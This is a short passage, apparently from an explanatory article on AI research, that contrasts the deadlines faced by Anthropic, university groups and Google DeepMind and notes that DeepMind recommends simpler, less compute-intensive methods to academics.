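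Teams also face different deadlines. Anthropic needs answers in time to decide whether to release its next model. A university group can more easily spend years on a small model. But Google DeepMind's team recommends its own approach to academics too, because simple methods usually need less computing power.
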